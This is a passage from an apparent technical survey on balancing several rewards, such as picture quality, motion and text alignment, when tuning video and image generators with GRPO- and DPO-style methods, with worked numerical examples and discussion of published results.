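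Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a smaller benefit from using GDPO instead of GRPO on programming. The two methods' average pass rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. They had deliberately given their rewards different weights, which may explain why equalizing the spreads helped less.

None of these experiments involved a video generator. The arithmetic applies to any set of scores, but the size of the gains may not carry over.

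### When weights are not enough

Giving two rewards equal spread does not make their goals equally easy to reach. In one mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues used GDPO and GRPO with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned the length limit within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped during that time. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and the effect was clear only at 0.25.

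Making one reward conditional on the other gave more control. An answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO and a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, because the model could no longer earn the length reward with short, wrong answers.

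For video, a similar rule could give the picture-quality reward only to clips whose motion score exceeds a threshold. A frozen clip would then get no reward for its clean frames. The threshold would have to depend on the prompt and be low enough for some clips in most groups to pass. Otherwise, the picture-quality reward would be zero for every clip and would not help train the generator.

Directly opposed rewards can also nearly stall training. Ichihara and colleagues trained language models on instructions with one reward model that favors long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. When each reward was normalized separately, the Llama model's score went from 5.26 to 5.28 on the first reward and stayed at 0.42 on the second. Ordinary GRPO raised the first to 5.56 but reduced the second to 0.37. The researchers consider staying near the original model the right outcome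 when both goals matter. A video developer might be less satisfied, because protecting motion is of limited use if picture quality doesn't improve.

### The covariance argument in CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues look more closely at the denominator that GRPO uses after summing the rewards. For two rewards, the variance of the sum is:

Var(r₁ + r₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2·cov(r₁, r₂)

With more rewards, the variance of the total is the sum of the rewards' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. For the four clips above, the variance is 1.25 + 0.1125 − 0.75 = 0.6125, so the standard deviation is 0.78. It would be 1.17 if the two rewards were uncorrelated and 1.45 if they agreed perfectly. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, a given difference in total score leads to smaller updates when rewards agree and larger ones when they conflict.

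Hu and colleagues want to keep this response to correlation, but they object that rewards with large spreads dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the variance of a single reward supplies 91.1% of the total, so a correlation of 0.98 between the other two has almost no effect. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

A = [(r₁ − μ₁) + … + (rₙ − μₙ)] / (√(sum of all correlations) + ε)

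The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts each pair twice. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

The numerator is still the raw sum, with any weights already included in the rewards. Hu and colleagues show that CorrGRPO changes the size of a group's update but not its direction, because all outputs in the group share the same denominator. It would therefore keep favoring the still clip in the example. The correlations there add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which leaves only ε in the denominator and produces a huge update toward stillness. Two video rewards will rarely oppose each other so exactly, but they could come close in a group of only four clips.

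CorrGRPO suits rewards whose scales were chosen to reflect priorities. In Hu and colleagues' programming experiments, for example, passing all the tests had a weight of 0.60 and correct formatting had 0.05. *Plan-R1* (2025), a method for planning trajectories, raises a related objection to GRPO's usual normalization. Dividing by a group's standard deviation gives extra weight to groups with small spreads, which can distort the priorities built into the reward scales. The scales of most video scorers don't reflect such priorities, so a developer would need to rescale the scores before using CorrGRPO. Hu and colleagues also describe a combination that keeps GDPO's separate normalization and uses correlations only in the final batch step.

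The CorrGRPO experiments covered programming, tool calling and the security of language-model agents, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest programming model had an average pass rate of 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. The security tests measured whether agents could complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On one benchmark, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the smallest model but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for the largest. These results are for language models, so they are only weak evidence of how video rewards would behave.

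### How LongCat-Video calculates its advantages

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes a calculation designed for a video generator. Each update uses 64 prompts and goes through these steps:

1. The generator makes four clips for each prompt from the same starting noise. The sampler adds fresh noise at one randomly chosen step among the first six of 16, so any difference in reward comes from that step.
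2. Each clip receives four scores: the two based on HPSv3, one for motion quality and one for text alignment.
3. For each reward and prompt, the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation over the four clips.
4. For each reward, it finds the largest of the 64 standard deviations.
5. It subtracts the group's mean from each clip's score and divides by this largest value.
6. It multiplies the resulting advantages by their weights, all of which are 1, and adds them.

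In symbols:

Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / σ_max,k and A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

The report justifies summing the advantages by treating each one, multiplied by the injected noise, as an estimate of its reward's gradient with respect to the predicted velocity. The gradient of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their gradients, so the advantages can be added with the same weights. The training loss also includes a KL penalty, discussed later with the other methods for staying near the reference model.

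Dividing by the largest standard deviation makes updates smaller for groups whose clips score almost the same. In the earlier example, where three clips score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, ordinary GRPO gives the last clip an advantage of 1.73. If the largest standard deviation in the batch is 0.10, LongCat-Video's formula gives it 0.15.

The developers do this because reward models make errors, which matter most when the real differences are small. Suppose a scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20, errors account for about 6% of the variance in the scores. In a group where that figure is only 0.01, they account for 96%. Ordinary GRPO scales the advantages in both groups to the same size, so nearly random rankings have as much effect as reliable ones. Dividing by the first group's standard deviation in both cases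 makes the advantages in the second group only about a quarter as large as those in the first.

A small spread can reflect a real difference between clips rather than noise. If a generator makes almost still clips for a prompt that describes running, all the motion scores may be low and close together. Training should reinforce the slightly livelier clip, but its motion advantage will be small. The method also doesn't correct a scorer that consistently gives still clips much higher scores, because that bias itself produces a large spread.

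The common denominator can also leave rewards with unequal influence. Suppose the group standard deviation for picture quality is typically 0.8 and at most 1.0, while for motion it is typically 0.1 and at most 0.5. Dividing each reward by its maximum standard deviation gives typical spreads of 0.8 and 0.2, so motion has a quarter of the influence despite its equal weight. Because each standard deviation comes from only four clips, the maximum may also vary considerably from batch to batch.

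A less extreme option is to divide by the standard deviation of all the scores in the batch. According to *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, the code for Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to flow models, does this. This denominator depends less on one unusual group, but it includes differences between prompts. If text alignment varies mainly because some prompts are harder than others, the denominator will be large and differences between clips for the same prompt will have little effect.

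In *Geo-Align*, Li and colleagues cite LongCat-Video's strategy, but their printed formula divides by each group's own standard deviation, with a minimum value to prevent very small denominators. This minimum limits noise amplification only in groups whose standard deviation falls below it. A group with a small standard deviation above the minimum still gets full-sized advantages.

LongCat-Video compared training with and without dividing by the largest standard deviation, and reports that dividing made training more stable. This is direct evidence from video about training stability, but it does not establish that the method preserves movement better than GDPO or a fixed scale.

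### Setting the first weights

None of these papers gives a complete procedure for choosing weights, but their results suggest the following one.

1. **Measure the spreads before tuning.** Generate several clips for each of perhaps 100 prompts, with the same resolution, guidance scale and sampler as in training. Score every clip with every reward, and compute the standard deviation separately for each prompt. The spread over all clips together would include differences between prompts, which GRPO removes. Record both the typical and the largest value for each reward.

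2. **Measure the correlations within prompts.** Subtract each prompt's mean from its scores before pooling them. The results show how much the rewards overlap and which of them conflict with motion. Watching the clips with the highest and lowest scores can also show whether a "motion" score is rewarding camera shake.

3. **Put the rewards on a common scale.** Dividing each score by its typical within-prompt standard deviation is a simple starting point. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, fixed means and standard deviations measured in advance worked almost as well as recalculating them for each group. However, they found that these statistics differed between datasets, which could make learning unstable, so a developer should repeat the measurement when the prompts or the generator change substantially. A fixed scale also avoids enlarging small differences in groups where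 the clips are nearly alike.

4. **Choose weights that allow for overlap.** After normalization, the correlation of reward i with the weighted total is:

   influence of i = (wᵢ + sum of wⱼρᵢⱼ over the other rewards) / (standard deviation of the weighted total)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j. Suppose two picture rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.3 with motion. With all weights at 1, each picture reward has an influence of 0.81 and motion has 0.22. Halving the two picture weights changes these to 0.53 for each picture reward and 0.61 for motion. LongCat-Video's equal weights for two HPSv3 rewards could create a similar imbalance, depending on how strongly those rewards are correlated.

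5. **Run short trials with clearly different weights.** A developer might try motion at half, equal and double the initial weight, with the same prompts and starting noise each time. Smaller changes may have no visible effect, as with the length reward in the GDPO experiments. LongCat-Video's full run took 500 updates, so 50 might be enough for a first comparison, although over-optimization may only appear later.

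6. **Adjust after looking at each reward separately.** Compare the trials on each unnormalized score and on the dynamic degree, and have people check the videos. If motion falls, the developer can raise its weight or reduce the weight of overlapping picture rewards. If a large change in the weights still has little effect, a conditional reward or a better motion scorer is a more promising next step. The weights can also change during training, which may help when the correlations shift as the generator improves.

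## Handling conflicts: changing weights and Pareto trade-offs

Fixed weights are appropriate only if the rewards relate to each other in the same way throughout a run. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) describes two ways this condition fails. If a motion reward is weighted heavily too early, the generator may learn to produce flicker and camera shake, which raise the motion score but make the picture worse. Later, the clips in a group may get nearly the same score on some reward, so GRPO has little real difference to learn from and its updates mostly reflect noise.

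### Weights computed from each group

Li and colleagues' method, TaRoS, recomputes the weights for every prompt:

1. Score each of the G clips with every reward, and compute each reward's mean over the group.
2. Subtract a threshold τ from the mean. The thresholds come from scores seen earlier in training, and most were close to 0.75.
3. Measure how well the reward separates the clips, using the Hoyer sparsity index:

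   S = [√G − (|r₁| + … + |r_G|) / √(r₁² + … + r_G²)] / (√G − 1)

4. Combine the two into a utility for reward j:

   gⱼ = h(meanⱼ − τⱼ) + b·(Sⱼ − Sⱼ₊₁)

Here h is a smooth rising function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and b sets the strength of the separation term. The rewards have a fixed order, starting with visual quality, and each one's separation is compared with the next one's.
5. Turn the utilities into weights that add up to 1: wⱼ = exp(gⱼ) / (exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K)).
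6. Add the weighted scores and compute ordinary GRPO advantages from the totals.

The Hoyer index measures the spread of the clips' scores relative to their level. It is 0 when all clips have the same score and 1 when only one clip has a nonzero score. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 0.17. Adding 0.5 to each score lowers it to 0.05, although the differences between the clips, and therefore GRPO's advantages, stay the same.

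Suppose four clips score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.85 for picture quality and 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for motion. With τ = 0.75, b = 0.3 and the sigmoid, the utilities are 0.51 and 0.44, and the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The weights are almost equal, and picture quality gets the larger one even though its scores are nearly identical, because the threshold term favors rewards with a high mean. A steeper h would give picture quality even more weight.

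This fits Li and colleagues' view that improvements in motion are hard to judge until the frames are clear. But when a generator makes nearly still clips, its motion scores are low, so the threshold term lowers the weight on motion just when motion most needs improvement.

TaRoS also adds the scores before normalizing them, so each reward's influence depends on its spread. In the example, motion's spread is about three times that of picture quality, and this gap matters far more than the difference between 0.52 and 0.48. A reward whose scores barely differ already has little effect on the total.

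The main experiments used Wan2.1, a family of open video generators. The baseline was DanceGRPO, an earlier adaptation of GRPO to image and video generators. In these experiments, it summed the rewards with fixed weights. Li and colleagues tried several reward models, including Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model that they prompted as a judge without further training. The table shows VBench totals for the generator with 1.3 billion parameters.

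| Tuning method | Reward model | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.58 |
| DanceGRPO | VideoAlign | 79.46 |
| DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoAlign | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.56 |

These gains are small. When both methods use the same reward model, TaRoS scores 0.38 points higher than DanceGRPO with VideoAlign and 0.84 points higher with the 72-billion-parameter judge. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. For the 14-billion-parameter version, tuning with the large judge raised the total score from 81.46 to 82.09 but lowered aesthetic quality from 65.33 to 60.68.

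It is also hard to tell from the totals how much the videos move. The published results for Wan2.1 cover nine of VBench's 16 dimensions and omit dynamic degree, which measures motion. On HunyuanVideo, another open generator, TaRoS improved the scores for smoothness, flicker and background consistency, but these would also improve if the videos moved less.

In a user study, 65 people each compared 20 pairs of videos from the tuned model and the original Wan2.1. They preferred the tuned model's motion in 48% of comparisons and the original's in 19%, and saw no difference in the rest. For visual quality, the figures were 52% and 17%. Because the baseline was untuned, the study supports tuning in general but can't separate the effect of the changing weights from that of the rewards.

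An ablation on VideoAlign's own scores is more informative. With three rewards, DanceGRPO lowered visual quality from 3.448 to 3.412, while TaRoS raised it to 3.501. Text alignment rose from −1.914 to −0.711 with TaRoS, but only to −1.172 with DanceGRPO. For motion quality the two methods were almost equal, at 0.309 and 0.302, up from 0.291.

Li and colleagues conclude from a further test that TaRoS is not very sensitive to its settings. But raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered motion quality from 0.36 to 0.28. That is below the untuned generator's score, and the drop is much larger than the gain over DanceGRPO. A developer who tries TaRoS should therefore tune b against a separate measure of motion.

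### Leaving out clips on which the rewards disagree

In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the weights fixed and choose which samples to learn from. They work with language models and, as in GDPO, start from advantages normalized separately for each reward. An answer is in conflict if its advantage is positive on one reward and negative on another. The conflict ratio is the share of such answers during training.

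Their strict rule drops every conflicting answer. A softer rule measures how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added:

SNR = |w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ| / (|w₁A₁| + … + |wₙAₙ|)

The ratio is 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel out completely. The algorithm keeps an answer if its ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8. It then multiplies the update for a prompt by the share of answers it kept, so prompts with many conflicts count for less.

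Applied to video, the rule could prevent some trades of motion for picture quality. For example, a nearly still clip might have an advantage of 1.5 for picture quality and −0.3 for motion. With equal weights, GDPO would reinforce it with an advantage of 1.2. The strict rule drops it. The softer rule gives a ratio of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, so it keeps the clip at a threshold of 0.5 and drops it at 0.8. Both versions treat a lively clip with slightly below-average picture quality the same way, so the generator would learn mainly from clips that are above average on both rewards or below average on both.

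The strict rule may keep few clips. If two rewards have roughly normal scores and a correlation of −0.3, about 60% of clips are in conflict. With four unrelated rewards, the rule would drop about seven clips in eight, which would often leave nothing in a group of four clips. The language-model results are consistent with this, since the strict rule generally did better with two rewards and the softer one with three.

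For tool calling with two rewards, the strict rule beat the better of GRPO and GDPO on all three models, by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The standard deviations over five runs ranged from about 1.6 to 5 points, so the advantage is uncertain for any one model.

The conflict ratio may be the most useful part for video, since a developer can record it in any GRPO run with almost no extra work. Liu and colleagues found that conflicts in tool calling peaked at different times for different models, but conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training. If picture quality and motion conflict throughout a video run, the run probably needs a different reward or a deliberate choice of balance between the two, because more training will not resolve the conflict.

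### Shifting the weights on a schedule

A developer can also plan the change in weights beforehand. *PhyPrompt* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this to make generated videos more physically plausible. It trained a language model to rewrite prompts and left the video generator, CogVideoX-2B, unchanged.

For each prompt, the rewriter produced four versions, and the generator made a video from each. An automatic evaluator then graded the videos from 1 to 5 on semantic adherence (whether the video matches the prompt) and physical common sense. The reward at step t of T was:

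R = w(t)·semantic + (1 − w(t))·physical, where w(t) = exp(−αt/T)

With α = 3, for example, the semantic weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.22 halfway through and 0.05 at the end. This schedule is meant to teach the rewriter first to preserve what the user asked for and then to add physical detail.

Wu and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed weights on 500 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of videos graded 4 or higher.

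| Reward for the rewriter | Semantic | Physical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 43.4 | 55.8 | 32.2 |
| Semantic only | 45.6 | 52.8 | 31.6 |
| Physical only | 39.4 | 65.2 | 33.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 45.0 | 60.2 | 35.4 |
| Schedule | 47.8 | 66.8 | 40.8 |

The schedule's lead of 5.4 points over fixed weights is 27 videos out of 500, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. That standard error leaves out variation between training runs. The schedule also differs from the equal split in two ways. It changes the weights during training, and it puts more total weight on physics, since the semantic weight averages only 0.32 over the run at α = 3. Comparing the schedule with a fixed split of 0.32 semantic and 0.68 physics would have shown whether the order matters.

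The result may not carry over to tuning a generator, because a rewriter can only change the prompt. In one published example, the rewriter changed a prompt about pouring wine so that the bottle "pours slowly and smoothly". Calmer action may be easier to render plausibly, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how much movement the videos contained.

The schedule also beat each single-reward run on that run's own measure. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the two goals support each other when training introduces them in the right order. The result also suggests that the single-reward runs did not reach their optimum, since a rewriter that had maximized semantic adherence should not lose to another on that measure.

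### Pareto dominance

The schedule has the highest value in every column of the table, so choosing it requires no decision about how much each goal matters. In other words, it Pareto-dominates the other options. Under the definition in *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026), one tuned model dominates another if its average reward is at least as high on every dimension and strictly higher on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no achievable model dominates it, and the set of all such models is the Pareto front.

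Suppose a developer has four tuned generators with these average scores:

| Generator | Picture quality | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.40 |

B dominates D, so the developer can discard D. None of the other three dominates another, because A has the cleanest picture, C has the most motion, and B lies between them on both. If these four were the only options, A, B and C would all be Pareto-optimal.

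A Pareto-optimal model isn't necessarily good. A generator that produces only perfectly clean still frames may be Pareto-optimal because no other model matches its picture score. People can use the concept to identify waste, such as D, but they still have to decide how much movement they want.

### What a weighted sum can reach

A developer who compares the generators by weighted sums will always choose one of the extremes, A or C, and never B. If picture quality has weight w and motion has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and C scores 0.9 − 0.7w. The higher of these is never below 0.55, while B always scores 0.50.

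This problem disappears if the generator can produce any distribution of videos. The average of a reward r over a distribution p is J(p) = Σ p(x)·r(x). If a share λ of the videos comes from p and the rest from another distribution q, then every reward's average is:

J(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λ·J(p) + (1 − λ)·J(q)

Any point on the line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the achievable averages form a convex set. By a standard theorem about convex sets, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes the weighted sum for some non-negative weights that are not all zero. In the example, taking half the videos from A and half from C gives 0.55 on both rewards. This dominates B, so B is no longer Pareto-optimal.

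The mixture's averages don't show how good each clip is. If A's clips are nearly frozen and C's are lively but rough, a viewer gets one or the other and never a clip that is reasonably good at both. A developer who wants every clip to meet a minimum standard needs a reward that reflects that standard, such as the conditional reward described earlier.

Several points may also tie for the best weighted score. When A and C are the best options and the weights are equal, A, C and every mixture of them have a weighted score of 0.55, so training could settle on any of them. A slightly higher weight on picture quality makes A the only best option.

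A KL penalty smooths this switch. Suppose the reference model produces A-type and C-type clips equally often. With β = 0.1, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the optimal share of A-type clips from 50% to 80%. With β = 0.02, the same change increases it to 99.9%. With a weak penalty, the balance between opposed rewards is therefore very sensitive to the weights.

A real generator cannot produce every distribution, because its videos come from one network with a limited number of parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks is not the same as mixing their videos. The achievable average rewards can therefore leave a gap like the one around B, where a model is Pareto-optimal but does not maximize any weighted sum of the rewards.

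In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) tuned one copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 for agreement with the text and another for aesthetics. The first scored 0.41 for text agreement and −0.17 for aesthetics, and the second scored −0.19 and 0.47. Picking one of the two at random for each image would average 0.11 and 0.15. Averaging the two models' parameters equally, a method known as Rewarded Soup, did worse on both measures, scoring −0.12 and −0.04.

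Training may also stop far from the optimum for the chosen weights. Fully optimized models with different positive weights would not dominate one another on their training rewards. But when Golan and colleagues trained five image generators with different fixed weights for photorealism and sketch style, they counted only two as non-dominated. This may be partly because they evaluated the models with different scorers from those used in training. Normalizing rewards within each group also departs from the theory, because the effective weights then vary from prompt to prompt and the run no longer maximizes one weighted sum of average rewards.

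Other ways of combining rewards can reach points like B. The Tchebycheff rule picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. With an ideal of 1 on both rewards and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfalls are 0.8 for A and C and 0.5 for B, so the rule picks B. Golan and colleagues tried a smooth version of this rule on images. It tended to drift toward photorealism at intermediate settings and covered a similar range of trade-offs to a weighted sum, so gaps in the front were not the main difficulty in that experiment.

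### Selecting samples and postponing the choice

Several methods for image generators avoid choosing one set of weights before training. An early one, Parrot (2024), expands the user's prompt with a second network and uses samples that dominate across all the rewards for reinforcement learning, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). Flow-Multi (2026) selects non-dominated samples in a similar way for GRPO. Both methods produce a single model, and the user cannot change its balance between rewards after training.

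Selection also becomes less strict as rewards are added. Among 16 samples scored by two unrelated rewards, about 3.4 are non-dominated on average. With four unrelated rewards, about 9.5 are, so more than half the group passes. Greater conflict between rewards weakens selection too. If two rewards rank the samples in exactly opposite orders, all of them pass, including a completely still clip. Pareto dominance can also supply preference pairs in which one video scores higher on every dimension.

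*Diffusion Blend* postpones the choice until generation. Cheng and colleagues tune a separate copy of the generator for each reward, all with the same KL weight. At every sampling step, each copy makes its prediction, and the sampler combines them with weights chosen by the user:

prediction = w₁·(prediction of copy 1) + … + wₙ·(prediction of copy n)

This is only approximately correct. The exact adjustment to the sampler depends on the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the images that could still emerge from the current noise, where β is the KL weight. Cheng and colleagues replace it with the average of r/β, which can be added across rewards. If r/β is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the two quantities are 0.105 and 0.100, but if it is equally likely to be 0 or 2, they are 1.43 and 1.00. The approximation is therefore less accurate when the KL penalty is weak or when the outcome is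 still very uncertain, as it typically is early in sampling.

On 1,000 test prompts, an equal blend scored 0.27 for text agreement and 0.21 for aesthetics. A model trained for equal weights scored 0.34 and 0.14, for the same weighted total. Blending doubled generation time, from 5.5 to 11.1 seconds per image. A faster variant, which picks one copy at random at each step with probabilities equal to the weights, took 5.6 seconds and scored 0.31 and 0.14. The tuning used only 25 prompts about the colors of objects, but the method also outperformed competing methods in a second test with 550 training prompts.

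The same technique can adjust how far the result departs from the original model. Blending the original and tuned predictions with weights of 1 − λ and λ approximates tuning with a KL weight of β/λ. Setting λ to 0.5 gives a milder version of the tuned model, while values above 1 exaggerate the effect of tuning.

*ParetoSlider* trains one network that takes the desired reward weights as an extra input. For each prompt, Golan and colleagues draw random weights, generate a group of images under them, and normalize each reward separately. Each reward has its own loss, which moves the network toward images with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones. The training objective multiplies each loss by its drawn weight, sums the results, and adds a KL penalty. The user sets the weights at generation time.

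Adding the weighted losses is equivalent here to computing one loss from the weighted sum of normalized advantages, because each loss depends linearly on the advantage up to a clipping limit of 5, and a normalized advantage cannot exceed 4.8 in a group of 24. *ParetoSlider* contributes the extra input, which allows the network to learn many balances at once.

Golan and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area of the region that at least one of a method's models dominates, measured from a fixed corner. In the earlier example, generators A and C cover an area of 0.32, and adding B raises it to 0.41. For photorealism and sketch style, *ParetoSlider* reached 0.870, rewriting the prompts 0.827, Flow-Multi 0.683, and the five models with fixed weights 0.435. The measure favors methods that offer several settings, and Flow-Multi had only one. In image editing,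 where following the instruction conflicts with preserving the original, *ParetoSlider* had a small lead over varying the guidance scale, at 0.574 to 0.561.

### What has been tried on video

Cheng and colleagues experimented only on images. For video, their standard method would run two or more large networks at every step. The random variant avoids this, but it would need to be tested on video, because switching between a network tuned for stillness and one tuned for motion might disturb the movement that the early steps establish.

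Golan and colleagues tuned a video generator, the 19-billion-parameter LTX-2, using 1,000 prompts and clips of 41 frames, or about 1.6 seconds. The two competing rewards were photorealism and the look of 3D animation. A vision-language model graded eight frames from each clip for style and content. The published examples change smoothly from one style to the other as the weights change, but there are no measurements for video like those for images. Neither reward measured the amount of movement, so the test shows that a video generator can respond to the extra input, but not that it can balance motion against stability.

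A slider between motion and stability would be useful because prompts call for different amounts of movement, but its weights would need to be restricted. *ParetoSlider* includes training cases where one reward has all the weight, so that the slider works up to its ends. This suits photorealism and animation, since someone might want either style alone. But training on motion alone would encourage shaking and flicker, and training on stability alone would push the generator toward frozen clips. Drawing the motion weight only from a middle range, such as 0.3 to 0.7, would keep both extremes out of training.

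## Building preference pairs from several scores

With GRPO, a developer balances the rewards by setting their weights. DPO learns only from pairs, so the balance depends on which video in each pair counts as the winner.

### The DPO loss and what β does

The derivation starts from the relation between reward and probability given earlier, r = β·log(p/p_ref) + β·log Z. Putting the rewards of a winner x_w and a loser x_l into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then means minimizing:

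loss = −log σ(β·[log(p(x_w)/p_ref(x_w)) − log(p(x_l)/p_ref(x_l))])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Diffusion and flow models do not provide these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of DPO for image generators, uses prediction errors instead. It adds noise to each video and has both the tuned model and the reference model predict that noise. A smaller error corresponds to a higher probability, because each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution centered on the model's prediction. If D(x) is the tuned model's squared error on a video minus the reference model's, the loss becomes:

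loss = −log σ((β/2)·[D(x_l) − D(x_w)])

At the start of tuning, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the tuned model's error shrinks on the winner or grows on the loser.

This loss has no separate KL penalty, but β still limits how far each pair moves the model. The margin m is the difference in brackets. Each pair's gradient has a weight of 1 − σ(βm/2), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 500, the weight drops to 0.1 once the margin reaches 0.0088. At β = 50, the margin has to reach 0.088, so the model moves much further before the weight falls that low. The gradient also contains β as a factor, but the Adam optimizer largely cancels it by rescaling its steps. Values of β are not directly comparable between papers, because implementations put different constants into the loss.

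The limit applies only to the margin. Suppose the tuned model's error rises by 0.01 on the winner and 0.03 on the loser. The margin is 0.02, and at β = 500 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007, even though the model now predicts both videos worse. DPO can therefore damage a generator while the loss improves, which is one reason to add the explicit anchors discussed later.

### Flow-DPO: constant or time-dependent β

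Liu and colleagues, who built VideoReward, adapted this loss to flow models under the name Flow-DPO. Since ε = xₜ + (1 − t)·v, an error in the predicted noise is (1 − t) times the error in the predicted velocity. Replacing noise errors with velocity errors therefore turns β into:

βₜ = β·(1 − t)²

With β = 500, the coefficient β(1 − t)² is 405 at t = 0.1 but 5 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.9, a pair therefore keeps influencing training until its margin is 100 times as large as a constant β would require. Liu and colleagues found that this version led to over-optimization, which they attribute to the weak constraint at high noise. They also suggest that training becomes uneven, because the same network weights serve every noise level. They instead drop the factor (1 − t)² and keep β constant.

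They tested both versions on an internal generator with one billion parameters. VideoReward relabeled the pairs from its own training data, and the video with the higher average of VQ, MQ and TA became the winner in each pair. The table shows how often, in percent, VideoReward scored the tuned model's video above the untuned model's on one set of prompts. It also lists VBench totals; the untuned model's VBench total was 83.19.

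| Method | VQ | MQ | TA | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on winners | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 | 82.31 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, time-dependent β | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 | 83.41 |

Reward-weighted regression is ordinary velocity training that gives more weight to videos with higher rewards. With time-dependent β, the tuned model won on motion in 91% of comparisons but lost on text alignment in about 72%, even though all three scores had equal weight in the choice of winners. Constant β improved all three scores, but its motion win rate was lower than with time-dependent β on every prompt set.

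When Liu and colleagues chose winners by text alignment alone, constant β again did better, with a text-alignment win rate of 65.49% against 55.95% on the same prompts. The three-score version did better still on these prompts, at 68.26%, but on a set of harder prompts it reached 73.24%, against 84.51% for the version trained on text alignment alone.

The win rates come from the model that supplied the labels, so they probably overstate the improvement. On VBench, constant β raised the total by only 0.22 points, and the benchmark's video quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19. Liu and colleagues also report a human study that supports the tuned model. They did not publish dynamic degree scores, so a higher MQ score could reflect steadier videos with less movement.

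Later work also changes which noise levels DPO trains on. Training normally draws the noise level t at random, while the sampler uses only a fixed series of levels. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) matches the training levels to the sampler's, so that the preference signal applies at the levels that affect the finished video.

### Three rules applied to the same clips

A generator usually makes several clips per prompt, and the developer has to use their scores to choose a winner and a loser. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the clip with the highest combined score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. With VisionReward, Xu and colleagues accept a pair only if the winner scores at least as well as the loser on every dimension. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also pairs the clips with the highest and lowest overall scores, but adjusts each clip's weight in the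 loss according to how much motion it contains.

The table shows invented scores for three clips for one prompt. Movement is the sum of the scores for object motion and camera motion.

| Clip | VQ | MQ | TA | Mean | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nearly still) | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 2 |
| B (moderate) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 3 |
| C (lively but rough) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |

The combined score makes A, the stillest clip, the winner and C, the liveliest, the loser. So training on this pair moves the generator toward A and away from C, even though A has the lowest motion quality of the three.

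The strict rule rejects that pair, as well as A against B, because both C and B beat A on motion quality. It accepts B over C, since B is better on two dimensions and equal on the third. If B's text alignment were 5 instead of 6, no pair would qualify and the prompt would drop out of the training data.

B still moves less than C, so even the strict rule slightly favors stillness here. Adding movement as a fourth dimension would prevent this, but it would also discard the pair of B and C, leaving no pairs to train on.

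McSc keeps the pair of A and C and computes two weights:

w_w = 0.5 + σ(movement of winner − movement of loser) and w_l = 2 − w_w

The difference in movement is −2, which gives A a weight of 0.62 and C a weight of 1.38. If the winner had moved more than the loser by the same amount, its weight would have been 1.38.

### Choosing by combined score: VideoDPO

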